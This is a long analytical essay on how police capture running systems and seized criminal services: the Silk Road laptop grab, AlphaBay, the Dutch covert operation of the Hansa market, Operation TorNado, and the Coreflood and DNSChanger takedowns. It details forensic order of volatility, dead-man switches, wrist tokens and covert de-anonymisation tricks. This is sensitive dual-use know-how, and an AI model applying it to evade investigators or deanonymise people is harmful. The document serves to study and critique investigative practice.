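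The USB drive also helped the prosecution because it held an older copy of the laptop's log of Silk Road business. The drive's copy ended on 19 September. The laptop's version worded that last entry slightly differently and continued to 30 September. A log updated over several weeks leaves older copies like this one. If agents had invented the log after the arrest, they would also have had to make an older version, encrypt it and put it on a drive in Ulbricht's home. The comparison does less to rule out a hacker who had been inside the laptop for months and could have changed the files before Ulbricht backed them up.

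Ulbricht had kept a surprising amount on the laptop, including a journal and 1,096 pages of chats with one associate, which he had chosen to save. Encryption may have made him feel safe enough to keep records he would otherwise have deleted, which is one reason a live capture can produce so much evidence.

### What the defence made of the crash

Ulbricht's lawyers argued that he had created Silk Road, handed it over and been lured back just before his arrest to take the blame, according to CIO's *Prosecutors tighten case against alleged Silk Road mastermind*. The login in the library could not disprove this, because it only showed who was at the keyboard that afternoon. Prosecutors needed the files on his laptop to show who had run the site in the years before, so the defence challenged those files.

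One defence argument was that the real Dread Pirate Roberts had hacked the laptop and planted them. Beeson conceded that it was hard to tell whether the machine had contained malware. The crash made this harder because it wiped the memory, where some malware leaves its clearest traces. The memory might have supported the defence's theory or helped to rule it out.

Dratel also argued that Beeson's archiving command had changed the access times, which record when somebody last opened each file. Beeson thought this was possible but didn't know whether it had happened. The objection was fair, because if somebody had planted a document, its access time might have shown that the laptop's owner never opened it. Dratel cited a 2002 document, Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving. Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving tells examiners not to run programs that change the access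 times of all files, and it names this command. Beeson said he wasn't specifically familiar with the guidelines.

The campaign page also correctly says that none of the agents' photographs carry the right time, but this is harmless because the errors are known and can be corrected. Kiernan's phone was still on New York time, three hours ahead, and Beeson's camera was 40 minutes slow. One of Kiernan's photographs also shows the laptop's clock at 3:17 pm, which matches his phone's corrected time to the minute.

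Prosecutors answered mainly with evidence from outside the laptop. They had obtained Ulbricht's emails from Google with a search warrant, and Courthouse News reported that the emails included receipts for a humidifier, petri dishes and other equipment that also appeared in a financial record on the laptop. Ulbricht had told friends on Facebook in early 2012 that he was in Thailand, and around the same time Dread Pirate Roberts was chatting about a holiday there. Anyone who planted the laptop's files would have had to match them to records held by other companies. The prosecutor, Serrin Turner, told the jury that the evidence had not been planted.

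The jury convicted Ulbricht. An appeals court upheld the verdict on 31 May 2017, according to Patterson Belknap's *In Lengthy Opinion, Second Circuit Affirms “Silk Road” Conviction and Life Sentence*, and President Trump later pardoned him. The handling of the laptop didn't prevent a conviction, but it might have if there had been no emails to compare with the laptop's contents. Investigators who plan a live capture should also collect outside records, because nobody can copy a running computer without changing it.

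### AlphaBay

The arrest of AlphaBay's administrator, Alexandre Cazes, on 5 July 2017 shows how a mistake at the server can affect an arrest in another country. AlphaBay was a much larger drug market than Silk Road. Cazes lived in Bangkok, and a second team, working at a server in Lithuania, accidentally crashed it.

The crash forced the team in Bangkok to start early. Cazes could now notice the outage, and if he concluded that police had his server, he could lock his laptop and start destroying evidence. But drug markets often fail for ordinary reasons, and an operator who sees an outage will probably first try to fix it, which requires logging in. The crash may therefore have made his laptop more likely to be open, although no team should count on that.

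Cazes was at home behind a gate, which gave the police in Bangkok a problem the FBI had avoided by using a library. They drove a car into the gate as if by accident, and Cazes came out to look. Officers found his laptop inside, open and unlocked. They used a ruse to get his phone unlocked.

The FBI had pulled the machine away from its operator. The police in Bangkok instead got an operator to leave his desk. This avoids a struggle over the keyboard, and no officer has to get within reach of him unnoticed. However, he may lock the screen out of habit before going to the door, or the laptop may lock itself after a few minutes, and then it is useless to the officers. They also have to get from the gate to the desk before anyone else in the house does.

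Investigators had less success with the Lithuanian server, which restarted with its disk encrypted. They couldn't read it for months. When two teams are working at once, they need to agree on who acts first. It is safest to leave the server alone until the arrest team has the laptop, since the laptop may contain the server's passwords and an early mistake at the server warns the operator. Copying the server beforehand, as the Reykjavik police did with Silk Road's, would also have limited the damage. AlphaBay's users, unaware of all this, looked for another market, and many chose Hansa.

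### The order of work

The two arrests suggest a procedure. Investigators first confirm that the operator is logged in, preferably to the service itself and not only to the computer. An undercover contact can do this by requesting an action that only a logged-in operator can take. An outage might also work, but it warns the operator. Investigators then separate the operator's hands from the keyboard in whatever way gives the least warning.

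After that, one person should do nothing except keep the session alive. Kiernan kept it alive while also taking photographs, clicking through pages and copying documents, but each extra task was a chance to press the wrong key or miss a warning that the screen was about to lock. A second person could have taken the photographs and written down each step and its time, which would have answered several of Dratel's questions.

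The team also has to decide whether to disconnect the machine from the network. Disconnecting keeps out panic commands, but it also ends any open chat, may close pages that the team hasn't photographed yet, and makes the operator appear offline to his partners. With a session like Ulbricht's, it makes sense to spend a minute or two photographing what is open and then disconnect, unless there is a reason to keep the operator apparently online.

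The usual rule, which forensic examiners call the order of volatility, is to start by copying whatever will disappear soonest. Memory comes before the disk because it changes constantly and is lost when the power fails. Dratel asked Beeson why he hadn't followed this order. Beeson accepted the general principle but called its application here arguable, and said he had chosen his order very carefully.

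There is a good argument for copying an encrypted laptop's disk before its memory, because copying memory can crash the laptop and make the disk unreadable. But memory contains the disk's encryption key, and copying memory takes minutes while copying a disk can take hours. If the memory copy succeeds, the team may be able to open the disk even if the laptop locks later.

Suppose that copying the memory has a chance *p* of crashing the machine, and that the session has a chance *q* of locking before the team finishes copying the disk. Suppose also that the team can extract the key from any good memory copy. Starting with memory then gets a readable copy of the disk with probability 1 − *p*, and starting with the disk gets one with probability 1 − *q*. The team should copy memory first when *p* is smaller than *q*.

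With invented figures of 5% for *p* and 15% for *q*, starting with memory is clearly better. For an examiner who has to look up how to do it, *p* might be 30%, and then the disk should come first. The case for starting with memory is stronger if it holds other evidence, such as traces of malware, and weaker if the examiner fails to find the key. Beeson seems to have been right about the order, given what he knew how to do, but a rehearsal on a similar laptop would have changed the calculation. His decision to copy a few valuable folders first is sensible in either case, because it disturbs the memory only a little and ensures that a crash doesn't leave the team with nothing.

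SWGDE and the RCFL both reserve cutting the power for a machine that is actively destroying data. An examiner who controls an unlocked session can instead try to stop the program doing the erasing. If that doesn't work within seconds and the team has the key, or a good chance of finding it, pulling the plug preserves what is left. If the team is unlikely to get the key, it may do better to keep the machine on and copy the most important files before the program erases them.

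Officers also shouldn't mistake ordinary activity for destruction, since a busy disk light could mean a backup or a download. When agents took Ulbricht's laptop, it was transferring a television interview, according to Courthouse News. An officer who took that for erasure and cut the power would have locked the disk unnecessarily.

### Tokens and phones that lock themselves

The methods used on Ulbricht and Cazes depend on the machine staying unlocked when its owner is no longer touching it. Some people prevent that with a token, a small device they plug into the computer and may attach to their wrist or clothing. When the token comes out, the computer automatically locks or switches itself off, so distracting the owner doesn't help.

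Such a token would have defeated the grab in the library, because pulling the laptop away from Ulbricht would have pulled out the token. The car at the gate would also have failed if Cazes had been wearing one when he walked to the door. Against a token, officers have to reverse Tarbell's order and hold the person still beside the machine, with the token in place, until somebody has secured it. That is harder than taking a laptop, and it leaves the operator's hands free for a moment. Officers watching a suspect before an arrest should therefore look closely at what he plugs in when he sits down. For the same reason, officers shouldn't unplug anything from a captured computer until an examiner knows what it does.

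Apple introduced a feature in 2024 that restarts an iPhone if it hasn't been unlocked for about three days, and Google announced a similar one for Android phones in 2025. After a restart, most of the phone's data stays encrypted until someone enters the passcode. Forensic tools have a better chance before the restart, because a phone that has been unlocked since it was last turned on keeps encryption keys in memory even when its screen is locked.

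This works like a dead-man switch with a mild effect. If the owner doesn't unlock the phone for three days, it locks its data more thoroughly. The countdown starts at the last unlock, not at the seizure, and keeping the phone charged and disconnected from the network doesn't stop it.

A laboratory with a queue of several weeks will therefore lose the better state on every phone it receives, unless it deals with them as they arrive. Beeson started on the memory of Ulbricht's laptop two days after the arrest. After the same delay, a phone last unlocked shortly before an arrest would have less than a day left of its three days. This is a good reason to seize a phone while it is unlocked, as the police did with Cazes, and to start copying it at the scene.

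### A dead-man switch in a home search

A case from Operation Alice appears to involve a real dead-man switch in a suspect's home. German authorities led the operation, with support from Europol, in 23 countries from 9 to 19 March 2026. *Operation Alice Exposes Fraudulent CSAM Platform* (Riehle, 2026) reports that investigators had spent about five years on a single person who ran more than 373,000 onion domains, over 90,000 of which advertised child sexual abuse material. The operator took payments and delivered nothing, but the payments led police to hundreds of customers.

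Police stepped in early when they found that a suspect lived with children. One such suspect was a 31-year-old father who had tried to buy a 70-gigabyte package for $20. heise online's *Operation Alice* (2026) states that during the search "data deletion was prevented by triggering a dead man's switch". The man had been convicted by the time the operation became public in March, so the search must have taken place before then.

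The sentence could mean that the man had a dead-man switch that would have deleted his data and the police stopped it, or that somebody set off a switch that stopped a deletion already under way. The first is more likely, because people install dead-man switches to destroy or release data and hardly ever to save it. The article is also translated from German, and a phrase that described the deletion could easily have been mistranslated as describing how police prevented it.

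Even on the first reading, it isn't clear that this was strictly a dead-man switch. "Triggering" suggests that somebody had to act, whereas a dead-man switch fires when somebody stops acting. If the man had to press a button, it was a panic command, and the police succeeded by keeping his hands away from it. If the switch depended on a signal from him, they had to find it and either keep the signal going or disable the switch before the grace period ended, which is much harder to teach. Officers can guard against both by keeping everyone in the home away from devices, switches and sockets, and by asking an examiner to check what is running, and what input it might need, before the suspect leaves the building.

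## Taking over the Hansa market without downtime

Even if an arrest sets off no triggers, a service's staff and customers soon notice that its operator is missing. Dutch police avoided this problem in 2017 when they took over Hansa, then the largest drug market in Europe. German police arrested its two administrators on 20 June, and the Dutch immediately began moving the market to their own servers. They ran it under the two men's names until 20 July.

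Most of the details come from two officers of the Dutch National High Tech Crime Unit, who described the operation in WIRED's *Operation Bayonet*. The US Justice Department and Germany's federal police didn't respond to the magazine's requests for comment, so the Dutch officers are the only source for parts of the story.

### Finding the servers twice

In autumn 2016 a security company told the Dutch police that it had found a Hansa server in a Dutch data centre. The police wouldn't name the company, but Afilipoaie and Shortis (2018) credit Bitdefender in *Crypto-market enforcement*. Tor hid the live market, which had up to 3,600 dealers, but the development server, where the administrators tested new features, was exposed on the open internet.

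The police got access to the data centre through the web host and installed equipment that recorded all traffic to and from the machine. The traffic led them to the live market's server in the same building and to two more servers in Germany. They copied every drive, which gave them a record of every sale and conversation in Hansa's history. One of the German servers also held years of the founders' private chats, which included both men's full names and one man's home address.

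Then the servers stopped showing activity. The officers suspect that the copying had alerted the administrators, who had moved the market to another hidden location, but they don't say how the administrators noticed. The copying may have interrupted or slowed the site, and with four servers in two countries there were several chances for that to happen.

The police lost track of the servers because they had copied them, but the copies also helped them find the servers again, because the founders' chats included a bitcoin address. Bitcoin payments are public, so the police could watch the address without touching anything the administrators controlled. In April 2017 somebody made a payment from it. The police used tracing software from Chainalysis to follow the money to a payment firm with an office in the Netherlands. After receiving a legal demand, the firm told them that the recipient was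 a hosting company in Lithuania.

Afilipoaie and Shortis write instead that the administrators revealed the Lithuanian location after their arrest. That doesn't fit the order of events, since the Dutch had already sent two officers to the Lithuanian data centre by then. Petra Haandrikman, who led the Dutch team, told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that her team knew where the servers were and asked Lithuania for permission to carry out its plan there. The Lithuanians readily agreed.

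The police could have ended Hansa during the winter. They knew who the administrators were, and could probably have found the new servers through the men's computers. Instead they waited for months so that they could take over the market, while drug sales continued. Those sales were part of the harm of the operation, although the police's own figures start with the takeover.

### A cover story and two arrests

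One administrator lived in Siegen and the other in Cologne. When the Dutch asked Germany to arrest and extradite them, they learned that German police were already investigating both men over Lul.to, a site that sold pirated e-books and audiobooks. The Dutch decided to use the piracy case as cover for the arrests, so that anyone who heard about them would have an explanation that didn't involve Hansa.

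The cover would work only if nobody who knew about the piracy case also knew that the same men ran a drug market. Hansa's four moderators, who handled its day-to-day problems, were the people most likely to make the connection. Either they didn't know their employers' real names or they didn't hear about the case.

On 20 June German police raided both homes, in two cities, at the same time. They timed the raids to catch the men at their keyboards, and seized the computers with the drives unlocked. They then signalled to the Dutch, who started the move.

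Haandrikman told KrebsOnSecurity that her team avoided an outage by first linking Hansa's database servers in Lithuania to servers in the Netherlands, so that the Dutch copy of the database recorded every change as it happened. The team then copied the website's code, and for a time two copies of the site ran side by side.

The team had to link its copy of the database to the original because the database changed with every order and message. Shutting the site down to copy it would have caused an outage that users would have seen, and an ordinary copy of the running site would have lacked whatever users did during the copying. A linked copy stays current, so the team could switch visitors over whenever it was ready. Visitors could keep using the same address, presumably because the police had taken the site's private key along with everything else.

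The move took three days. Everyone would have noticed an outage that long, but the original site kept working until the replacement was ready. In the race described earlier, the team could tolerate a large *c* because it had removed the most obvious sign of the takeover. Thirty days passed between the arrests and the closure, but the police say they ran Hansa for 27 days, probably because they counted from the end of the move.

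The administrators' silence toward their moderators was a more urgent problem than the servers. Under questioning, the two men handed over their login details, including those for Tox, the chat program they used to talk to the moderators, though WIRED doesn't report how soon. The police couldn't count on their cooperation, which was another good reason to seize the computers unlocked. With the chat program already open, the police might have been able to keep answering the moderators without the login details.

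Neither WIRED nor KrebsOnSecurity reports that the police found an automatic trigger on Hansa's servers, or that the administrators had promised anyone a regular sign of life, as the operator of the abuse forum Childs Play had done with his users. The Dutch police therefore had to deceive people but, as far as anyone has reported, did not have to get past a dead-man switch.

### Passing as the administrators

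The officers studied logs of the two administrators' conversations with moderators and users to learn how the men wrote and what they normally decided. A team then took turns impersonating them.

Much of the work was settling disputes. A buyer might complain that a package never arrived, while the seller insisted he had sent it. Moderators passed the disputes they couldn't resolve to the administrators, who were now the police. Gert Ras, the head of the unit, said the police did this better than the real administrators had, and that users were very happy with the service.

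Hansa suited this kind of impersonation because its staff knew each other through typed messages, and the police had years of examples to imitate. The moderators would not hear an unfamiliar voice unless somebody asked for a call. The police would have had more trouble with a question about something the two arrested men had discussed only in person, although they could have asked the men for the answer. The agent posing as Cirrus on Silk Road had to answer a similar question.

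When a team impersonates an administrator, each officer has to know what the previous one promised, or the administrator will contradict himself. A team can also answer at any hour, whereas the two original administrators in Germany had to sleep. A suspicious moderator could have asked why the service had become faster. Apparently nobody did, perhaps because people are less inclined to investigate a service that has improved.

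The work needed officers who could keep a database running and others who could calm an angry drug dealer without breaking character. Matthijs van Amelsfort, who later headed the unit, said in The Record's *The 'game-changing' attitude behind a very creative dark web takedown* that the unit deliberately mixes technical specialists with traditional detectives. He finds it much easier to teach policing to a technician than to teach a detective everything about cybercrime. A technician can get police powers, limited to cybercrime, after three months of training.

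### What the police changed on the site

Once they controlled Hansa, the police rewrote parts of its code to identify users and to get at their money.

| Part of the site | What it did before | What the police made it do | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Stored them only in scrambled form | Keep a readable copy | Passwords of people who logged in |
| Messages | Encrypted them for the recipient | Save the text before encrypting it | Many buyers' home addresses |
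| Product photos | Removed hidden data, such as where the seller took the picture | Save the original first | Locations of more than 50 dealers |
| Sellers' backup file | Gave sellers a harmless text file | Give them a spreadsheet that contacted the police when opened | Internet addresses of 64 sellers |
| Payments | Required more than one party's approval | Drop that requirement | 1,200 bitcoins |

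The message trick worked because Hansa offered to encrypt messages for its users. A buyer who used this option sent his address to the server unencrypted and trusted Hansa not to keep a copy. If he had encrypted the message on his own computer first, the police would have saved only the encrypted text.

Changing the photo feature couldn't recover metadata that Hansa had already removed from pictures, so the police deleted every photo on the site and blamed a technical fault. Sellers uploaded their pictures again, and this trick alone gave the police the locations of more than 50 sellers.

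The backup file was meant to let sellers recover their bitcoin after 90 days even if Hansa disappeared. The police replaced it with an Excel file. When a seller opened the file, his computer contacted a web address unique to him and so revealed its own internet address, which Tor would normally have hidden. Unlike the substitute server in the Retadup operation, the file made a suspect's computer do something new, and the police couldn't know beforehand which country that computer was in.

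The police got the money because they changed how Hansa handled payments. Hansa used bitcoin's multi-signature feature, which requires several parties to approve a payment before anyone can spend it. On a drug market those parties are typically the buyer, the seller and the market, and any two of them can release the money, so police who hold only the market's key can't take it. The Dutch disabled the feature during the last month, which let the market move the coins alone. The 1,200 bitcoins they seized were worth about $12 million when WIRED published its account in 2018.

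Nobody outside could see that the server was saving passwords, but every seller could see that his photos were gone, and a careful one could have wondered why a text file had become a spreadsheet. WIRED describes the police as growing more aggressive over the month. This was sensible because they would have lost less if they had been discovered in the last week than in the first.

The tricks aimed at sellers located at most about 115 of them, or 3% of the 3,600 Hansa had at its height, and that assumes no seller fell for both the photo trick and the backup file. The police did much better with buyers, who had to give someone a delivery address for the drugs. They collected at least 10,000 home addresses, and IBTimes UK's *Hidden websites seized* (2017) gives the same number for foreign addresses alone. NL Times' *Dutch police takes down international dark web market* (2017) also reports about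 500 Dutch buyers.

The police also reported having at least some data on 420,000 users. Most of them must have registered before the takeover, since even 5,000 new users on each of the 27 days would have added up to only 135,000. For anyone who didn't come back after the takeover, the police probably had little beyond what an ordinary copy of the database would have given them.

### The rush from AlphaBay

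Shortly after the Dutch found the Lithuanian servers, the FBI told them it was closing in on AlphaBay, a far larger market than Hansa. The Dutch realised that if they controlled Hansa before AlphaBay closed, many of AlphaBay's users would come straight to them.

Haandrikman told KrebsOnSecurity that the FBI wanted AlphaBay's closure to look like an exit scam, in which a market's owners disappear with their customers' money. AlphaBay went offline in early July, about two weeks after the Dutch had taken over Hansa, and the authorities announced nothing. Users who noticed large bitcoin transfers, apparently from AlphaBay's wallet, took them as signs of a scam, according to Afilipoaie and Shortis. Users who believed they had been cheated had no reason to suspect the police and went looking for another market.

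Eventually more than 5,000 people a day were registering at Hansa, eight times the usual rate. The servers could handle the load, but the investigators fell behind because Dutch law required them to track every illegal sale on the site, about 1,000 a day, and report it to Europol, the European Union's police agency. They closed registration to catch up.

Hansa's users accepted the closed registration because other drug markets had also turned away new customers after a rival closed. Some praised the decision, believing it would teach the newcomers Hansa's rules, which banned firearms and child pornography. Others started selling their Hansa accounts on Reddit, including one that went for $40 about five minutes before the police reopened registration.

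Accounts differ on how long Hansa paused registration. WIRED reports that the pause lasted ten days and began after the news that police had seized AlphaBay, which broke about a week after AlphaBay went down. Ten days from then would have run past Hansa's closure on 20 July, but Haandrikman described reopening registration before the closure. Her figure of "a few days", given on the day Hansa closed, is more likely, unless the pause began before the news broke.

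### Letting the drug sales continue

During the 27 days, people made about 27,000 transactions on a market run by the police. The police told NL Times that the operation was legal because it was an infiltration, and IBTimes UK reported that the police had judicial authorisation. A judge's approval shows who took responsibility, but people can still reasonably ask whether the police should have run the market.

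The police recorded the sales and also acted on some of them. NL Times reported that when someone traded a large quantity of drugs, detectives immediately tried to trace its source and informed the countries involved. Haandrikman said her team also watched for large amounts going to one place. Ordinary small orders seem to have gone through.

Ras answered the objection by saying that the sales "would have taken place anyway" on another market. Good evidence supports this. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that trade on other markets grew after police closed Silk Road and its successor. An ordinary takedown of Hansa would probably have sent most of its buyers elsewhere within days.

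The reply is weaker for the last two weeks, when AlphaBay was also closed. Some AlphaBay users might have taken longer to find another market, or given up, if the police hadn't been running a reliable and unusually well-managed one. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the unit's hope that the operation would damage trust in all such markets. If closing Hansa deterred people from buying drugs, each week of delay allowed some sales that an earlier closure would have prevented.

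Fentanyl, an opioid so strong that a small error in the dose can kill, was the only drug the police banned from Hansa. On 20 July KrebsOnSecurity described the ban as only a few days old, so fentanyl was on sale for most of the time the police ran the market. Haandrikman said that a Hansa moderator started the discussion about banning fentanyl and that her team then joined in.

The police could probably have banned fentanyl in the first week. They may have worried that a sudden ban would look odd, but Hansa already banned other goods, and users strongly supported the fentanyl ban when it came. People who would otherwise have bought fentanyl elsewhere can still die from what they buy on a police-run market, and the police often had their addresses. Unlike warning every fentanyl buyer at once, banning the drug would not have exposed the operation.

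The reporting duty may also have limited the harm by making the operation harder to continue, since each extra day added about 1,000 sales that somebody had to record. The prosecutor Martijn Egberts told NL Times that the authorities stopped after 27 days because they had gathered enough information.

### Where the dealers went

On 20 July the police replaced Hansa with a seizure notice and a link to a page listing drug buyers and sellers they had identified or arrested. By the time WIRED published its account, they had arrested a dozen of Hansa's top sellers but only one buyer, who had bought in large volumes. They had also made about 50 "knock-and-talks", visiting buyers at home to tell them that the police had their details. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration announced similar visits to suspected opioid buyers across the country, based on Hansa's data.

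The unit also wanted users to stop trusting drug markets in general. Van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO tested this soon afterwards. In *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, they looked at the 195 sellers who registered on the rival Dream Market between 1 July and 15 August 2017. They used a search engine for drug markets to find where each seller had traded before, and also checked whether sellers had changed their names or their PGP keys, the encryption keys that customers use to recognise them.

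Of the 195 sellers, 117 had come from AlphaBay, Hansa or both. Only 1%, about two sellers, had traded on Hansa alone, while half had traded on AlphaBay alone. The other 78 had no history on any market. The researchers suspected that many of these were old sellers who had given up their reputation and customers to start over under new names. They concluded that the operation showed "the first signs of game-changing police intervention".

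The small number of sellers who moved from Hansa to Dream Market is less striking given that Hansa was a much smaller market than AlphaBay. AlphaBay had about 40,000 sellers, according to one of its staff, and about 98 of them came to Dream Market without having traded on Hansa. At the same rate, Hansa's 3,600 sellers would have produced about nine. Hansa's sellers also had less time to move, since Hansa closed 26 days before the study ended and AlphaBay closed 42 days before. Allowing for that, one would expect five or six sellers from Hansa. The study found about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The count also leaves out anyone who already had an account on Dream Market.

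The timing is better evidence. No new sellers registered on Dream Market on 22 and 23 July, just after the police revealed their operation. After that, the number of new sellers without a history rose, while arrivals from Hansa stopped. This looks like a frightened community, and counting only Hansa sellers would not have shown it. But van Wegberg acknowledged in an interview for The Next Web's *Study* (2017) that his team couldn't prove the new sellers were old ones using new identities.

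Even if they were, the result isn't entirely good for the police. A dealer who abandons his name loses his customers, but he also becomes harder to connect with his earlier crimes. More than half of the 117 sellers with a known history changed neither their name nor their key, although most of them came from AlphaBay, where the police hadn't been secretly reading messages.

Nicolas Christin, a Carnegie Mellon researcher who has measured these markets for years, was more cautious. He told WIRED that the operation had caused a lot of upheaval in the short term, but he didn't know whether it had lasted. Buyers and sellers were still flocking to Dream Market, and some sellers had set up their own invitation-only sites. The TNO study couldn't settle this, because it covered only one market and less than four weeks after Hansa's closure. It also left open whether the effect would last.

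Any loss of trust didn't keep large new markets from appearing. Archetyp, which police closed in June 2025, had more than 600,000 users (Lahousse, 2026, *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen*), more than the number of Hansa users on whom the Dutch had any data. Such markets might have grown even more without the Hansa operation, but nobody can observe that.

### Arrests from seized markets: Operation TorNado

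A seized market's records can lead to arrests long after the site is gone. On 12 November 2026, Europol and the US Justice Department announced the results of Operation TorNado, in which police in 14 countries pursued people who bought and sold on the dark web. King (2026), in *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*, reported that the operation ran from May 2025 to October 2026 and led to 354 arrests, 132 of them in the United States. Police seized more than $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency.

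Operation TorNado went after people who had traded on five markets that were already offline: Archetyp, Bohemia, Nemesis, Kingdom and Tor2Door. Frank (2026) wrote in *Darknet-Razzia* that investigators built on what they had learned from seizing several large platforms. Bureaucracy Times' *Operation TorNado Nets 354 Arrests and $234 Million* (2026) attributes the same point to the Justice Department. So TorNado drew on data from seized markets, though Hansa wasn't one of them. Police also pursued people on forums, in messaging services and in single-seller shops, and the reports don't give the number of arrests from each source.

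Earlier operations worked in much the same way. In 2021, Operation Dark HunTOR led to 150 arrests, mainly through evidence from the servers of one market, DarkMarket (Eurojust, *150 arrested dark web drug bust police seize eur 26 million*). Operation RapTor had led to 270 arrests by May 2025. Paganini (2025), in *Operation RapTor led to the arrest of 270 dark web vendors*, quoted Europol as saying that it had compiled intelligence from three seized markets and passed it to national police forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Dark Web Sting Sees 270 Arrested* names four markets behind RapTor, all of which reappear in TorNado, so the same seizures were still providing leads when TorNado began.

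This makes the case for copying a market's data stronger than the case for running the market. None of these reports mentions police secretly operating any of the five TorNado markets, and investigators still identified people from what they had seized. Running Hansa for a month gave the Dutch police things that a copy could not, such as readable messages, passwords and money that multi-signature payments would have protected. Investigators who want those things have a reason to take over a market, but a good copy may be enough if they mainly want to know who traded with whom.

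Even with the data, police reach only a small fraction of users. If all 354 people arrested in TorNado had used Archetyp, they would have made up about 0.06% of its users. Some countries mostly questioned people instead, such as Finland, which made one arrest and carried out 159 interrogations (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*). Zorz also reported Europol's assessment that criminals still move quickly to new platforms when police close a market, and that markets are splitting into smaller ones, each specialising in one kind of crime.

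## Keeping expected signals going after a seizure

The Dutch police kept Hansa's moderators calm by answering them as the arrested administrators would have. Machines and people uninvolved in the crime may also rely on signals from a seized system. If those signals stop, an infected computer may keep stealing passwords, a household may lose its internet connection, or a forum's members may conclude that the police have arrested its owner.

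### Coreflood

Coreflood was a malicious program that recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. The Department of Justice estimated in April 2011 that it had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. Krebs on Security (2011) linked it to several thefts from American companies, including $241,866 from a defence contractor in Tennessee.

Each computer infected with Coreflood regularly asked a command server for instructions. If no server answered, the program kept running and collecting passwords. Unplugging the servers would not have stopped this, and the operators could have retrieved what it collected if they ever regained contact.

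The FBI therefore used a substitute server. On 12 April 2011 it seized five command servers and 29 domain names, and a court let it respond to the infected computers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Preliminary Injunction* (2011), which extended this permission two weeks later, describes the method. An infected computer found its command server by looking up one of the domain names. The court ordered the companies that managed those names to direct the lookups to a substitute server at the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), a non-profit known for its internet software. The companies also had to lock the accounts so that the operators couldn't change the records back. When an infected computer asked for instructions, the substitute server told Coreflood to stop running.

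The command stopped Coreflood but didn't delete it. The U.S. Government explained in *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) that Coreflood tried to run again whenever somebody switched on or restarted the computer. The substitute server therefore had to reply with the same command every time. If it had failed for a morning, Coreflood would have been running again on every infected computer switched on that morning.

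The government did not need to keep any of this secret once it controlled the servers and domain names. The day after the seizure, it emailed the court papers to the 13 unnamed defendants, and nobody appeared in court to object.

The method worked partly because Coreflood was an old botnet that accepted commands from any server at the right address. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) pointed out that many newer botnets already checked that a command came from their own operators.

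### Stopping the program or removing it

Coreflood could also uninstall itself on command, but officials chose to begin by only telling it to exit. ISC's president, Barry Greene, described the approach to Krebs on Security as "baby steps". No US law enforcement agency had tried to take over a botnet this way before.

Even so, Chris Palmer, technology director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that nobody could be sure what a command would do on other people's computers and that it might "blow up some important machine", according to eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently* (2011). His warning applies more strongly to removing Coreflood than to stopping it. If stopping it had caused a problem, restarting the computer would have brought the program back, but a deletion that goes wrong may leave a computer that doesn't start.

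Paul Ducklin of the security company Sophos raised a worse possibility, that the operators might have changed the stop command to erase the victim's disk. The police would then trigger the self-destruct themselves, on innocent people's computers. A team can guard against this by reading the program's code and trying the command on a test machine first, but it would have to check each of the several versions of Coreflood that were in circulation.

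The FBI tried the uninstall command on infected test computers, and Neumiller (2011), in *Declaration of Briana Neumiller*, swore that it had worked without affecting users' files. The FBI then asked owners for written consent. By June it had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 victims, none of whom reported any harm, according to Krebs on Security (2011). Given the numbers, most of the victims were probably large organisations.

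Asking victims for consent avoided a legal argument about removal, but it was slow. The FBI had directly notified hundreds of victims by then, but only a small share had accepted the offer. The FBI could reach the owners of most infected computers only through their internet providers, and it couldn't ask them for a signature until it knew who they were.

The court also allowed the substitute server to send the stop command only to computers that appeared to be in the United States. The FBI could record only the sender's internet address, the network port and the time of each contact. The judge found that ordinary warrants were impractical and that the measure was "minimally intrusive". The limits were sensible, but they meant that the FBI never knew how many computers it was answering, because it couldn't look at the data needed to distinguish one machine from another.

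### What the falling numbers mean

Check-ins from infected computers in the United States fell from about 800,000 on 13 April to under 100,000 on 22 April. Neumiller dated the seizure to 12 April, so both figures were counted after the substitute servers had started answering, although eWeek treated the first as a count from before the raid.

The figures count contacts, so a computer restarted three times in a day could check in three times. A computer left on would check in, receive the stop command and drop out of the count with Coreflood still on its disk. Some of the fall may therefore have come from computers that were still infected but had not been restarted.

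Check-ins fell by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% in other countries, even though the FBI wasn't sending stop commands abroad. The U.S. Government presented the difference as evidence that the court's order was working. It may have been, but American victims had also received more warnings, which could explain the whole difference.

The foreign figures suggest that most of the decline didn't depend on the stop command. Taking away the operators' servers probably mattered more. The operators had regularly sent out new versions of Coreflood to stay ahead of antivirus software, and once they couldn't, the antivirus companies caught up.

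The stop command gave victims time. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the program had already stopped, the staff could investigate and repair the damage without first stopping the machines from leaking data.

In June the FBI told the court that it no longer needed the substitute server. The server took a lot of work to monitor, and the number of infected computers had stopped falling. Coreflood would start spying again on the computers that still had it, but its operators could no longer reach those computers or receive data from them through the seized domain names. That was tolerable as long as the government kept the names, though eWeek had reported in April that new versions were already spreading from servers the FBI didn't control.

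American courts have since approved similar operations. The Department of Justice cited Coreflood and two later cases, GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Dridex in 2015, in a filing against another botnet, Kelihos. It also asked for a search warrant in case a judge decided that replying to a victim's computer counted as a search.

It is unclear whether the 2026 actions of Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against botnets and other malware, used substitute servers. The number of servers or domains seized doesn't show this, because police can seize both without replying to the bots. A court order permitting replies to infected computers would be better evidence, as would a count of computers that checked in after the seizure, like the one Avast published for Retadup.

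### DNSChanger

Coreflood's victims lost nothing when the FBI stopped the program. The victims of DNSChanger depended on the criminals' servers for their internet connection.

When someone types the name of a website, their computer asks a name server for the site's numerical address. The DNSChanger malware altered the settings of computers and home routers so that they asked name servers run by criminals, who could then choose which websites people reached. On 8 November 2011 the FBI, NASA's inspectors and the Estonian police arrested several of the people behind it, according to US-CERT's *DNSChanger Malware* (2012). The FBI also wanted the gang's equipment in New York as evidence.

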